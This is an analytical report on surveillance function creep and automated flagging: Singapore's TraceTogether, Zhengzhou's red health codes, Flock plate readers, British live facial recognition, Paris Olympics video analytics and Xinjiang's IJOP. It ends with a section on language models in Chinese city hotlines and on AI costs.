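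Balakrishnan's promise was wrong when he made it. Under the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC), police can order anyone to hand over data for a criminal investigation, and nothing exempted TraceTogether. Police had asked for its data once, for a murder in May 2020. In late October a member of the public asked Balakrishnan whether police could use the data in a murder case, and his staff found that they could and already had, according to Mothership (2021), a Singapore news site. The government told parliament on 4 January 2021, after an MP asked. "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC," Balakrishnan (2021) said in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*. The opposition Workers' Party (2021) asked why nobody else in government had corrected the assurances, which several ministers had repeated for months. The question is fair, since the police presumably knew their own powers.

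This function creep broke no law. In February, Parliament passed an act that confined police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, such as murder, terrorism and kidnapping, regardless of any other law. An official who misused the data could face a fine of up to $20,000, two years in prison or both, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). The act permitted more uses than ministers had promised but fewer than the law had previously allowed, because until then the police could have demanded the data for any crime. Some MPs wanted the list to include molestation, but the government refused, as Tan (2021) explained in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*.

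The police gained almost nothing from the TraceTogether data. The murder suspect did not have the app, and police had made no further request by April 2022 (Shanmugam, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, 2022). The government closed the system and had deleted the data by 1 February 2024, except for the data from the murder case, which police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction years later (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry*, 2024). That is a sensible reason, but in 2021 Balakrishnan had told parliament that such data would be deleted once the court proceedings ended. Since the suspect did not have the app, the data presumably came from somebody else.

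### Red codes in Henan

In April 2022, four small banks in Henan, a province in central China, shut their online services, and customers could not withdraw their savings. Many travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. In June their Covid-19 health codes turned red. A red code was supposed to mean infection or possible infection, and it barred people from transport and public places.

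Feng Xianbin, who headed the social governance department of Zhengzhou's epidemic control command centre, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, decided to turn depositors' health codes red and told two officials and a deputy manager at the city's big data company to do it. Investigators counted 1,317 people whose codes were turned red, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. Of these, 446 had reached Henan. The other 871 were outside the province, and their codes turned red when they scanned a Zhengzhou venue code from home. One depositor said that four relatives registered at the same household also got red codes.

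This is the clearest case here because the approved purpose was disease control, the new use was stopping a protest, and investigators found that the five officials had broken the province's own rules on changing health codes. Their penalties were disciplinary rather than criminal. Feng lost his party and government posts, Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion, and the other three received demerits. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* pointed out that the announcement did not explain how officials had obtained a list of the banks' customers. The new use depended on that list, because the health system had no reason to hold data on where people banked.

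The penalties had limited effect. In July, weeks after the announcement, depositors were again finding red codes on their phones, according to Sixth Tone. Caixin's *Career Rehabilitation of Punished Chinese Officials Raises Eyebrows* (2024) reports that two years later Zhang again had a senior post in Zhengzhou.

### A security floor in Rio's operations centre

When Luque-Ayala and Marvin visited Rio's operations centre in 2014, they concluded that coercion belonged to the state government's separate control room. That separation has since shrunk. In 2024 the city started CIVITAS, an intelligence and surveillance centre that supports the police. In January 2026 CIVITAS moved into new quarters covering almost a whole floor of the operations centre, and its staff grew from 38 to 110, according to Rio de Janeiro City Hall (2026). Its annual budget rose from R$16 million to R$180 million.

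Rio de Janeiro had more than 5,000 cameras in what it calls its electronic fence by October 2025, and wants 20,000 by 2028. It plans to monitor every road in and out of the city. It chooses camera locations partly by crime patterns and the police's need for reinforcement (Rio de Janeiro City Hall, 2025), whereas the old operations centre looked mainly for traffic jams. In June 2026 the city also agreed to exchange data nationwide with the Federal Highway Police, partly to catch cars with cloned number plates.

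Mayor Eduardo Paes has publicly defended all this, saying that the state is responsible for public safety but the city can help, and that it would be "unacceptable" not to have the technology to do so. Buying new cameras for policing is not function creep, but using older traffic cameras for the fence is, and the city probably does this with some of them. The mayor has at least announced the change, so voters can object to it, but his announcement does not bind the police the way Singapore's act did.

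### Licence plates and immigration agencies

Flock Safety, an American company, runs plate-reading cameras for police forces and towns in more than 4,000 communities. Each force can let others search its records, which makes the cameras far more useful for finding a stolen car that has crossed a county line. Sharing also lets a distant agency with a different job search the records of a camera on a suburban road.

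Illinois tried to prevent this. It authorised plate readers on expressways in 2020 to investigate shootings and carjackings. In 2023 it banned sharing plate data with police investigating undocumented immigrants or out-of-state abortions, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). In June 2025 the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, began an audit after reports that Texas police had searched Flock data nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. Flock says that her family had reported her missing and that nobody was charged, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*.

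The audit sampled 12 local forces and found in August that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the federal border agency, had access to Illinois data through a pilot programme with Flock. Flock's leadership had not known about the pilot, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias' Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*. The company then paused its pilots with federal agencies nationwide. In September Giannoulias found that police in the suburb of Forest Park had given CBP access, as ABC7 Chicago's *Illinois audit finds Forest Park police shared license plate reader data* (2025) reports. The supplier had authorised the new use in the first case and a police force in the second, and state law forbade both. These findings do not prove that CBP used the data to find immigrants, and Giannoulias did not say that it had, as Maryland Coordination and Analysis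 Center's *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies* (2025) notes.

San Diego's new plate readers had the same problem. The police acknowledged deliberately sharing data with federal agencies, including CBP, nearly 50 times in 2024, according to OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (2025). The police's own memo, *Update on Automatic License Plate Reader (ALPR) Use Policy and Audit Improvements* (McAndrew, 2025), describes "a handful of instances". The police say that none involved immigration and that the agencies never searched the database directly. But California law bars local police from sharing plate data with any federal agency for any reason, and the San Diego police stopped sharing it only in April 2025.

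Cities have reacted differently. San Diego's council voted in December 2025 to keep its 500 cameras. In March 2026 San José kept its network under tighter rules, while nearby Mountain View ended its contract, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026). In September the council of Oceanside, north of San Diego, voted 4–1 to spend $30,000 of a federal grant on its 18 Flock cameras, despite public opposition (inewsource, 2026). At least 30 American cities have cancelled or declined contracts since early 2025, few compared with Flock's more than 6,000 customers, according to figures from Kurrant, a small local news site.

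### Open changes and covert ones

Whether officials announced a new use and whether the law allowed it are separate matters, and these cases include nearly every combination.

| New use | Announced beforehand? | Lawful at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego police use streetlight video, 2018 | No | No city rule forbade it |
| Singapore police request contact-tracing data, 2020 | No | Yes |
| Singapore lets police use the data for serious crimes, 2021 | Yes, by act of parliament | Yes |
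| Zhengzhou turns depositors' codes red, 2022 | No | No |
| San Diego adds plate readers, 2023 | Yes, with a council vote | Yes |
| Rio expands security cameras, from 2024 | Yes, by the mayor | The city says it only assists the police |
| San Diego police share plate data with federal agencies, 2024 | No | No |
| Border agency gains access to Illinois plate data, 2025 | No | No |

Defenders of open extension argue that it is just a change of policy, since governments may learn that a tool has a second use and an elected body can weigh it. Balakrishnan asked MPs which of them would refuse if the parents of a kidnapped child found the child's token and begged the police to unlock it. That is a good argument for letting parliament decide, but it doesn't justify letting people sign up under a false promise or resolve what to do with the information they had already handed over.

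One fair approach is to apply a new purpose only to data collected after the change. In Singapore the difference would have been small, because phones deleted contact records after 25 days and users could leave the programme. People in San Diego cannot avoid driving past streetlights, so they depend much more on the council to ask the right questions before it votes.

### Why nobody asks for approval

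City councils mostly vote on purchases, so a new camera network comes before the council because it needs a contract and a budget. A new use for footage the city already holds may need only one official's permission. In 2010, San Diego police tried to connect public and private cameras across the city, but the feeds were mostly useless because the software was incompatible with their own. By 2018, the city's streetlights were recording thousands of street corners on one system, and police could get the footage just by asking.

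The other cases took just as little effort. Zhengzhou's officials gave an instruction to three people. Access to Flock's network depends partly on a sharing setting. Singapore's police already had the legal power and needed only to invoke it. Retrieving data by hand still takes work, which can limit new uses until better software removes it. San Diego's 2019 procedure, for example, had a manager weigh each request against that work.

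Pooling data also multiplies its possible uses faster than any committee could review them. Hangzhou counts uploads from 101 departments and localities, which makes 5,050 possible pairs even if each new use combines data from only two of them. A committee that gave each pair one hour would need almost two and a half years of full-time work. Most of the pairs would be useless, but an official who thinks of a useful one sees a quick solution to a real problem and may not notice that it is a new purpose.

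### How the safeguards held up

Legal purpose limits worked best in Singapore, where the police made no request in the 14 months after the act, but they had made only one before it, so the act was barely tested. In Illinois, the ban did not prevent the border agency's access, but it gave Giannoulias a reason to look for it and the authority to stop it. San Diego's police were sharing plate data in 2024 even though the state's justice department had issued guidance on the law in 2023. Limits can also expire. Lorinc points out in *There's no killer AI app for cities* that California's ban on facial recognition with police body cameras ended in 2023 and the legislature has not replaced it.

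Council approval forced San Diego to hold the public debate it had skipped in 2016. It did not stop the expansion, because the council could overrule its privacy board and narrow its own ordinance. It also did not settle every later deal. In December 2025 two councilmembers asked the police to consider other suppliers, but by April the police had quietly signed another agreement with Flock, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

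Deletion rules limit how far back anybody can search. San Diego's police keep plate records for 30 days, while the county sheriff keeps them for a year, so a search of the sheriff's records can go back about twelve times as far. But deletion does not remove copies that other agencies have already taken. It would not have protected Henan's depositors either, because officials used the codes to stop people at that moment and did not need their history.

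Portland, Oregon, imposed the most complete limit by setting its General Electric sensors, the same ones San Diego used, to keep no video, so the police had nothing to ask for. San Diego's city attorney noted in 2019 that the city could do the same at any time by setting the retention period to zero. The drawback is that Portland gave up the kind of evidence that solved murders in San Diego.

Access logs help only if someone independent reads them and reports what they find. When San Diego's plate readers went live, a wrong setting let other California forces search them from 29 December 2023 to 17 January 2024. An internal audit caught the error, and Flock corrected it the same day. But the police left it out of their February 2025 annual report, and it came to light only after a public records request. The San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report* (2025) gives the number of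 outside searches as 12,914, although the department's own daily counts add up to 12,814. The harm was probably small, since at most 41 of the 500 cameras were on, but the omission and the uncorrected total reflect poorly on the checking.

The department has since required quarterly audits of at least ten uses of each technology. Its officers ran more than 140,000 plate queries in a year, or about 35,000 a quarter. If 1% of those were improper, a random sample of ten would miss all 350 about nine times in ten. A sample of 300 would miss them all about once in twenty. The police also say they check searches weekly, and one reviewer of the report asked them to state how many searches each review covers. Counting outcomes would also help. The technology played a key role in 294 cases, or one for every 476 queries.

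Penalties had the weakest record. Singapore wrote prison terms into its act and has reported no use of them. Zhengzhou dismissed or disciplined five people, yet red codes came back within weeks. Flock lost some contracts in Illinois, which may hurt a company more than a reprimand hurts an official. But that loss falls on the supplier even where a police force granted the access.

### The cases nobody counted

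These cases came to light by different routes. Reporters called councillors in San Diego, a citizen wrote to a minister in Singapore, depositors complained online in Henan, and a state official ordered an audit in Illinois. Each route requires someone who notices the new use and someone who has to respond. Function creep that causes no visible harm, or that happens where people are afraid to complain, will mostly go unrecorded. Officials in Henan targeted a large, angry group whose members could compare phones. If they had turned 13 health codes red instead of 1,317, the depositors might have blamed a software error.

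Systems that kept to their purpose are also missing, because newspapers rarely report on them. Portland appears here only because a lawyer in another city mentioned it in a memo. These cases therefore cannot show whether misuse of data by command centres is common or rare. Several of the cases are American, which probably reflects records laws and local newspapers more than the conduct of American police.

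A random audit would estimate how often forces break the law. Illinois came closest to one, but 12 forces is a small sample. Even if all 12 had complied, about a fifth of the state's forces could plausibly still have been breaking the law. With 100 compliant forces, that figure would drop to about 3%.

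## Automated flagging of people in Xinjiang and in live facial recognition

In Zhengzhou, officials picked out a group of bank customers and turned their health codes red. With automated flagging, software instead checks everybody and selects people for officials to look at. Most of the people it checks are of no interest to the police, so even a small error rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones.

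### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose cameras scan 1,000,000 faces, 100 of which belong to people on a police watchlist. The software flags 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other faces. The police receive 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 8% of the alerts are correct. If the software wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 instead, false alerts fall to about 100 and the share of correct alerts rises to about 47%.

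In general, let p be the share of faces that belong to people on the list, h the share of those that the software catches (the hit rate), and f the share of all other faces that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are correct is:

ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

When p is small, half of the alerts are correct if f is about equal to ph. In the example, that means an f of 9 in 100,000, or about one false alert for every 11,000 faces. The supplier of the first system could truthfully say that it classifies 99.9% of faces correctly, although more than nine in ten of its alerts are false.

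The police can change f by adjusting the threshold, which is the similarity score a pair of faces must pass for the software to raise an alert. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people on the list. A longer list also raises f, because the software compares each face with every entry. If each comparison has the same small chance of a false match, expanding a list from 1,800 people to 18,000 would raise the rate from one false alert per 10,000 faces to about one per 1,000.

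### Live facial recognition in Britain

British police mostly use live facial recognition from vans parked in busy streets. If a face matches nobody on the watchlist, the software immediately deletes the data for that face. If it matches, officers compare the two images and decide whether to stop the person. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, the British parliament's science and technology office, and the government plans to buy 40 more vans.

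London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses live facial recognition most. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts from more than 3 million faces (0.0003%) between September 2024 and September 2025. POST counts 2,077 alerts in total, so 99.5% of them were correct. In 2020, 87.5% of the Met's alerts were false, according to South West Londoner, a local news site.

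Much of that improvement must come from better software and settings, but the Met also scans crowds that contain more people on its watchlist. It had one correct alert for about every 1,450 faces, compared with one per 11,000 in the example. The Met takes the cameras to areas with more crime, and its watchlist includes people under court-imposed conditions as well as fugitives.

The national requirement allows a much higher rate of false alerts than the Met recorded. Police must have fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces, according to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026). At that limit, the 3 million faces the Met scanned would have produced 3,000 false alerts, more than the 2,067 correct ones.

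| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 | about 3,100 |
| Met's fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 | about 2,700 |
| British Transport Police, to September 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 | none made |

The British Transport Police, who cover the railways, spent £320,000 on their trial, Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. Their false alert rate was as low as the Met's, but the cameras led directly to no arrests. By June, the cameras had scanned 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. At the Met's rate of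 correct alerts, that many faces would have produced more than 200, so bad luck can't explain the result. The watchlist may have been short or badly chosen, or the threshold may have been too strict. The police extended the trial to November and moved some of it to Underground stations, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026).

### What the alert counts leave out

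A little under half of the Met's correct alerts led to an arrest (962 of 2,067). In some of the other cases, officers stopped people only to check that they were obeying a court order. These checks can be worth making. In July 2025 an alert in Lewisham led officers to a man whose court order barred him from hiding his internet history. They found a private browsing app on his phone, and he received a 20-month sentence. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The other 27 had done nothing wrong that day, but no count of false alerts includes them.

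Police also have no record of people on the watchlist who walk past without triggering an alert. To measure how often this happens, University of Cambridge researchers recruited nearly 200 people to walk past the cameras during an Essex deployment. The system identified only about half of those on the watchlist, and false matches were extremely rare, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. The missed matches do no harm to passers-by, but they make the system a poor way to check that a dangerous person is not in a crowd.

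According to Computer Weekly, the Cambridge study also found that the system was more likely to identify men than women, and significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. Unlike a false alert, this unfairness affects people the police do want to find. If two men are wanted for the same offence and one is Black, he is more likely to be caught. Essex paused its deployments when it received the study. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, then tested the same software and found no statistically significant disparity at thresholds of 55, 60 and 65. Essex now uses 55.

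Essex Police's scientific adviser said that lowering the threshold to 51 would add 1.7% to identifications and 0.23% to the "proportion of false alarms". It is unclear from the force's summary whether the second figure is a share of all faces or of alerts. If it is a share of all faces, the change would add 2,300 false alerts per million people and break the national limit, but if it is a share of alerts, the change would add hardly any.

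The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people whom the system falsely flagged in London were Black. The Met pointed to the small sample. If half of the people who passed the cameras were Black, eight or more out of ten would occur by chance about once in 18 times. If a quarter were, it would occur about once in 2,400 times. A watchlist with many Black men on it would also make a false match more likely for a Black passer-by, even if the software handled every face equally well.

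Police also search databases with images from old footage, and the evidence of bias is stronger there. POST reports that 2025 tests of a widely used search algorithm found more false matches for Black and Asian faces, with the most for Black women. Police used such a search to link a face to one of over 16.5 million records, and the technology played a part in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

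### A man stopped for resembling his brother

Officers are supposed to catch the mistakes of live facial recognition software. On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge station, the software matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) reports that officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, made him prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. According to South West Londoner, the stop lasted 30 minutes, although he showed several identity documents. The Met later paid him a settlement.

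The Met says that, of the ten people falsely flagged in its 2024–25 reporting year, officers did not stop four and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. If those times are right, the harm was modest. Thompson's case shows how it can be greater when an officer expects the person to disprove an alert. A stricter threshold would help little in such a case, since brothers look alike.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in the High Court and lost in April 2026. The court considered whether the policy left officers so much discretion over where and when to use the cameras that their decisions could be arbitrary. The claimants did not argue that using the technology was disproportionate, and the judges wrote that they were not concerned with its merits. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial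 Recognition*, the commissioner, Mark Rowley, followed the news of the ruling by claiming "It works", which the court had not considered.

### Do the cameras reduce crime?

The Met says that crime around the Croydon cameras fell 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. The announcement gives no comparison area, so crime may have fallen just as much elsewhere. It also reports one arrest for every 35 minutes of use. For 173 arrests, that comes to about 100 hours in six months, so the cameras were off about 98% of the time. Arresting 173 wanted people may have prevented some crimes, but those arrests seem unlikely to explain the whole fall.

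According to Big Brother Watch, a Cambridge study found that live facial recognition in Essex had no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments. The group says Essex Police had scanned 2.5 million faces, and the force reports just over 120 arrests, or one for about every 21,000 faces. That is a seventh of the Met's rate, which is a reason to judge each deployment separately instead of assuming that other forces will get London's results.

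### Video analytics at the Paris Olympics

France tested software that flags situations instead of identifying people. A law of May 2023 let police and transport operators analyse live camera images at large sporting, festive and cultural events, without facial recognition, until March 2025. The software looked for eight things, such as people in forbidden areas, abandoned bags, dense crowds and fires. *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), by the Comité d'évaluation that the law set up, covers the Paris police, the RATP (the Paris metro operator), the SNCF (the national railway) and the city of Cannes.

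The RATP counted its alerts during the Olympics and recorded how many had any operational use.

| Type of alert | Correct | False | Share correct | Operationally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden area | 1,222 | 324 | 79% | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 22% | 2 |
| Dense crowd | 305 | 41 | 88% | 1 |
| Total | 1,569 | 516 | 75% | 14 |

Three quarters of the alerts were correct, but under 1% mattered. Better software can't easily close this gap, because most correct alerts were for something harmless. The SNCF had 270 alerts for abandoned objects during the Games, of which 168 were false, often because of benches, puddles or reflections. Another 81 correctly identified cleaning equipment that staff had left out, and only 21 were relevant. The committee considered it more serious that the software sometimes flagged people who were sitting still, including homeless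 people, as abandoned objects.

At the Cannes film festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms. Operators dealt with 25,639, and none required sending anyone to the scene. Operators who see thousands of useless alarms have good reason to stop checking them carefully. After the city raised the thresholds, operators found the alerts more useful. At the Christmas market, officers went out to check one alert, which was for a blunt sword that someone had won at a fairground stall.

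Users could also avoid false alerts by choosing settings that produced almost no alerts. The RATP set the speed that counted as a dangerous crowd movement so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics, and nobody could tell whether the software would have detected a real stampede. The committee said that missed events were hard to measure.

The Games were in some ways an unfair test of the software because police and volunteers were everywhere, so someone had usually seen a problem before the software flagged it. The Paris police credited it with one intervention that would not otherwise have happened, an intrusion on a large, thinly patrolled site at Vaires-sur-Marne. The software helped more where staff were few but close enough to respond, and the RATP halved its response time after an alert. The SNCF did not use the software in stations where nobody could arrive in time.

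The committee found that the experiment as designed had a "limited but real" operational value and did no harm to civil liberties. The French Sénat concluded that the results were too patchy to justify either keeping the system or dropping it, and noted that all four users liked it. Dumortier (2026) points out in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, a rights league's article, that by parliament's own account the software had not contributed significantly to security at the Games. The government has still proposed another round for the 2030 Winter Olympics, and an Assemblée nationale report examines that proposal. A trial is a weak safeguard when an inconclusive result becomes a reason to extend it.

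### New Orleans and São Paulo

From 2022, New Orleans allowed its police to use facial recognition to look for specific suspects in serious cases. Politico examined records of 15 searches from the first year. Nine found no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that police had also been receiving live alerts on their phones for two years from more than 200 cameras run by a private non-profit, Project NOLA. The alerts contributed to at least 34 arrests. The city's rules did not permit general scanning, and the police chief had paused the alerts shortly before the article appeared. Nobody published a count of scans or false alerts, so we cannot tell from the arrests how many people officers stopped by mistake.

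São Paulo's camera programme, Smart Sampa, compares faces in the street with a list of fugitives. In 2025 the city put up a public screen, nicknamed the *prisômetro* ("arrest-o-meter"), that counts the arrests. By Campbell's reasoning this indicator is risky to display, because it rises with every arrest and does not fall when a court releases someone the police detained by mistake.

### What the Xinjiang platform collected

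Police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, have used automated flagging on a far larger scale and with far worse consequences. The region is home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. According to estimates that Human Rights Watch called credible in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the authorities had detained up to a million of them in political education camps since late 2016. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), supplied by a state-owned military contractor, helped officials decide whom to detain.

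Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officials used to communicate with the platform. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered it to find out what information it collected and what it flagged for officers to investigate. The platform linked records to each person's national identity number. These records included the movements of phones, identity cards and vehicles, electricity use, visits to petrol stations, family relationships, and details that officials collected on home visits, such as height and car colour.

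Software flagged deviations from what the authorities considered normal. People could be investigated for using a phone registered to someone else, using more electricity than usual, staying abroad "too long" or leaving their registered area without permission. The app treated 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and virtual private networks. It also treated avoiding the front door and not socialising with neighbours as suspicious. A person could come under suspicion because a relative had a new phone number or foreign links.

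Some of the rules concerned religious acts, such as donating to a mosque or preaching the Quran without permission. Most did not mention religion or ethnicity, and most had no clear connection with terrorism. Human Rights Watch concludes that fighting real terrorism was not a central aim of the system. The app also scored officials on how they carried out their tasks, so they had a reason to act on its flags.

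### One week in June 2017

Leaked Communist Party documents show what happened after people were flagged. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published them in 2019 as the China Cables, which contain a manual for running the camps and four bulletins about the platform. A specialist in classified Chinese documents told the consortium that the documents matched every template he had seen, according to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019).

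The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers 19 to 25 June 2017 in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. That week, the platform sent local governments the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people.

| What officials did | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
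| Placed them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained them on criminal grounds | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

Officials locked up about two thirds of the people flagged, and almost another quarter were people they had not yet managed to detain. The bulletin contains small errors, either in the original or in translation, that don't affect the general picture. For example, its four prefecture totals add up to 200 more than 24,412.

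In other bulletins, the grounds for flagging could be ordinary. *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) lists at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account with the same identity card three or more times in under two years. *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) lists 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas.

Bulletin 14 also describes faulty data. Some of the people flagged had moved away, some phones and identity cards were in the wrong name, and some cards belonged to dead people. The bulletin calls people who are hard to check "risks within risks" and orders officials to track them down, whereas a system meant to avoid false alerts would treat these faults as reasons to drop a case. It was more lenient with public officials, who could write a guarantee with their employer if their check found no problem.

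### China's account and the limits of the sources

The Chinese government says its measures in Xinjiang counter separatism, terrorism and extremism, and that its technology finds terrorists "with precision". It describes the camps as vocational training centres, and its embassy in London called the leaked documents fabricated. There had been deadly attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. According to a government white paper of March 2019, the authorities had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014.

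Even taken at face value, that figure does not support the claim of precision. It comes to about 50 arrests a week across the whole region, while the platform flagged about 500 times as many people in one week in four prefectures. The arrests were probably not spread evenly, and 2017 may have had more than its share, but that could hardly explain a gap that large. China's law also defines terrorism and extremism broadly enough to cover some beards and veils.

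Human Rights Watch examined only one version of the app, from November 2017, without logging in or connecting to the servers. It could see the categories on the screens but not the formula that combined them or how often each led to detention. The bulletin covers one week at the height of a campaign, and local officials supplied the results. They had an incentive to report many detentions, because the region's security chief, Zhu Hailun, had told them in a handwritten note on the bulletin to step up the checks and report back. Some of the 15,683 people might have been detained without the platform, since police also used lists and informants. Xinjiang's governor said in December 2019 that everyone in the camps had graduated, but outsiders have had little chance to check this or to find out how officials use the platform now.

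### When accuracy makes things worse

The London and Xinjiang systems can go wrong in different ways. A London alert is false if it matches a face to the wrong person. If the Xinjiang platform flagged a man for using WhatsApp and he did use it, the flag was accurate but the rule was unjust, which testing the software's error rate would not have revealed.

Some of the 5,508 people whom officials could not yet detain were probably safe because the platform had an old address or the wrong name for them. Correcting those records would have done more harm by sending more people to the camps.

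The consequence of a flag matters as much as the number of errors. A thousand false alerts that each delay an innocent person for five minutes take up about 83 hours in total, while holding one person in a camp for a year takes up 8,760. A British police force with a high false alert rate but short, polite stops could therefore do less damage than an accurate system with a watchlist of protesters. The Met's rules do not allow such a watchlist, but the software would work just as well with one.

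### Unrest, purchases and later protest

Accurate flagging could help governments suppress protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studied whether facial recognition does so in China. It compared about 9,000 episodes of unrest, taken from a database of events in news reports, with nearly 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. After unrest in an area, the local government bought significantly more facial recognition in the following quarter, along with more high-resolution cameras.

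Places with more unrest bought more facial recognition, so the researchers could not tell whether the purchases worked just by comparing protests in places that bought a lot with those in places that bought a little. They used the weather instead, because it affects how likely people are to protest and no government controls it. Suppose that fine weather raises the chance of a protest from 4% to 8% in a city with little facial recognition, and from 4% to 5% in a city with a lot. The cameras would then seem to have prevented three of the four extra percentage points. The researchers found this pattern in their data, with weather that favoured protest leading to less unrest where local governments had already bought more of the technology.

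Although the weather is random, cities' camera purchases are not. A city that buys cameras after a riot may also hire police, pay informants or settle the original grievance, and any of these would weaken the effect of good weather on unrest. If the city also put more pressure on journalists, fewer protests would reach the news, and the database would undercount unrest. The researchers say they cannot precisely estimate how much unrest the technology prevented.

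The contracts also record purchases, not use. If many of the Chinese cameras were broken, as some of India's were, the effect of the working ones would be larger than the study suggests. Even a system with a poor hit rate could keep people at home if they believe it works. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know where the cameras worked, what else the police had bought, and how many protests newspapers did not report.

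## What more capable AI would change

The software in the French trial could look for only eight kinds of event, and facial recognition can only compare faces. A language model, software that has learned from vast amounts of text to read and write, can handle documents as different as a noise complaint, a police report and a supplier's contract. Vision models can do much the same with pictures. Command centres have always collected more than their staff could look at, and these models let them examine much more of it. The models help less with departments' mismatched records, and hardly at all with broken sensors or officials who do not want to share information.

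### Reading every call

In October 2026 a reporter listened in as a resident called Beijing's 12345 hotline about a noisy building site. While the operator typed, an AI assistant looked up the relevant guidance, wrote a summary and suggested which office should handle the complaint. When the call ended, the system produced a work order and sent it to the subdistrict, according to 法治网's *走进北京12345热线大厅 感受接诉即办的数智与温度* (2026).

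The hotline took 25.8 million requests in 2025, more than 70,000 a day, and has about 1,700 operators, according to 新京报's *7年多 北京12345受理约2亿件诉求* (2026). Models now also check call recordings and work orders, and the hotline is exploring automated follow-up calls. A model can read every request, whereas supervisors spending three minutes on each would need 1.3 million hours a year, the work of about 700 full-time staff.

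Other Chinese cities have moved in the same direction. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a Chinese think tank's count of at least 72 provincial and city governments that had deployed DeepSeek's model by early March 2025. Guiyang used the model for a chatbot, its hotline and emergency dispatch. In Shenzhen, Longgang district connected it to the systems of more than 20,000 civil servants, according to Shenzhen Government Online, and 70 AI "public servants" in Futian district handle 240 administrative processes, according to Sixth Tone. In the small north-western city of Jiayuguan, a locally run model cut the time staff spend on a work order from eight minutes to three, according to the news report *嘉峪关12345热线平台提升智能化服务水平* (于, 2026).

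These figures come from the governments that run the systems, and they mostly measure paperwork. Saving five minutes on a form does not get a streetlight repaired sooner if the repair crew is already busy.

Summarizing a case file is also easier than judging the case. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Habib and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language tools could follow cases through the records of a large Canadian child-welfare agency, working with the agency. The tools could signal progress and gaps in the work, but they failed to detect cases whose course depended on a social worker's discretion, where staff most wanted help. Newer models may do better, but they cannot detect a concern that the social worker never wrote down.

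### The work that stays expensive

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

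*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the fall in price, ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year depending on the test and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye also find that the fall slows from 75-fold a year when models first reach a given level to 4.7-fold two years later. Models a year or two old can probably sort complaints easily, so the slower figure may be the better guide for a city.

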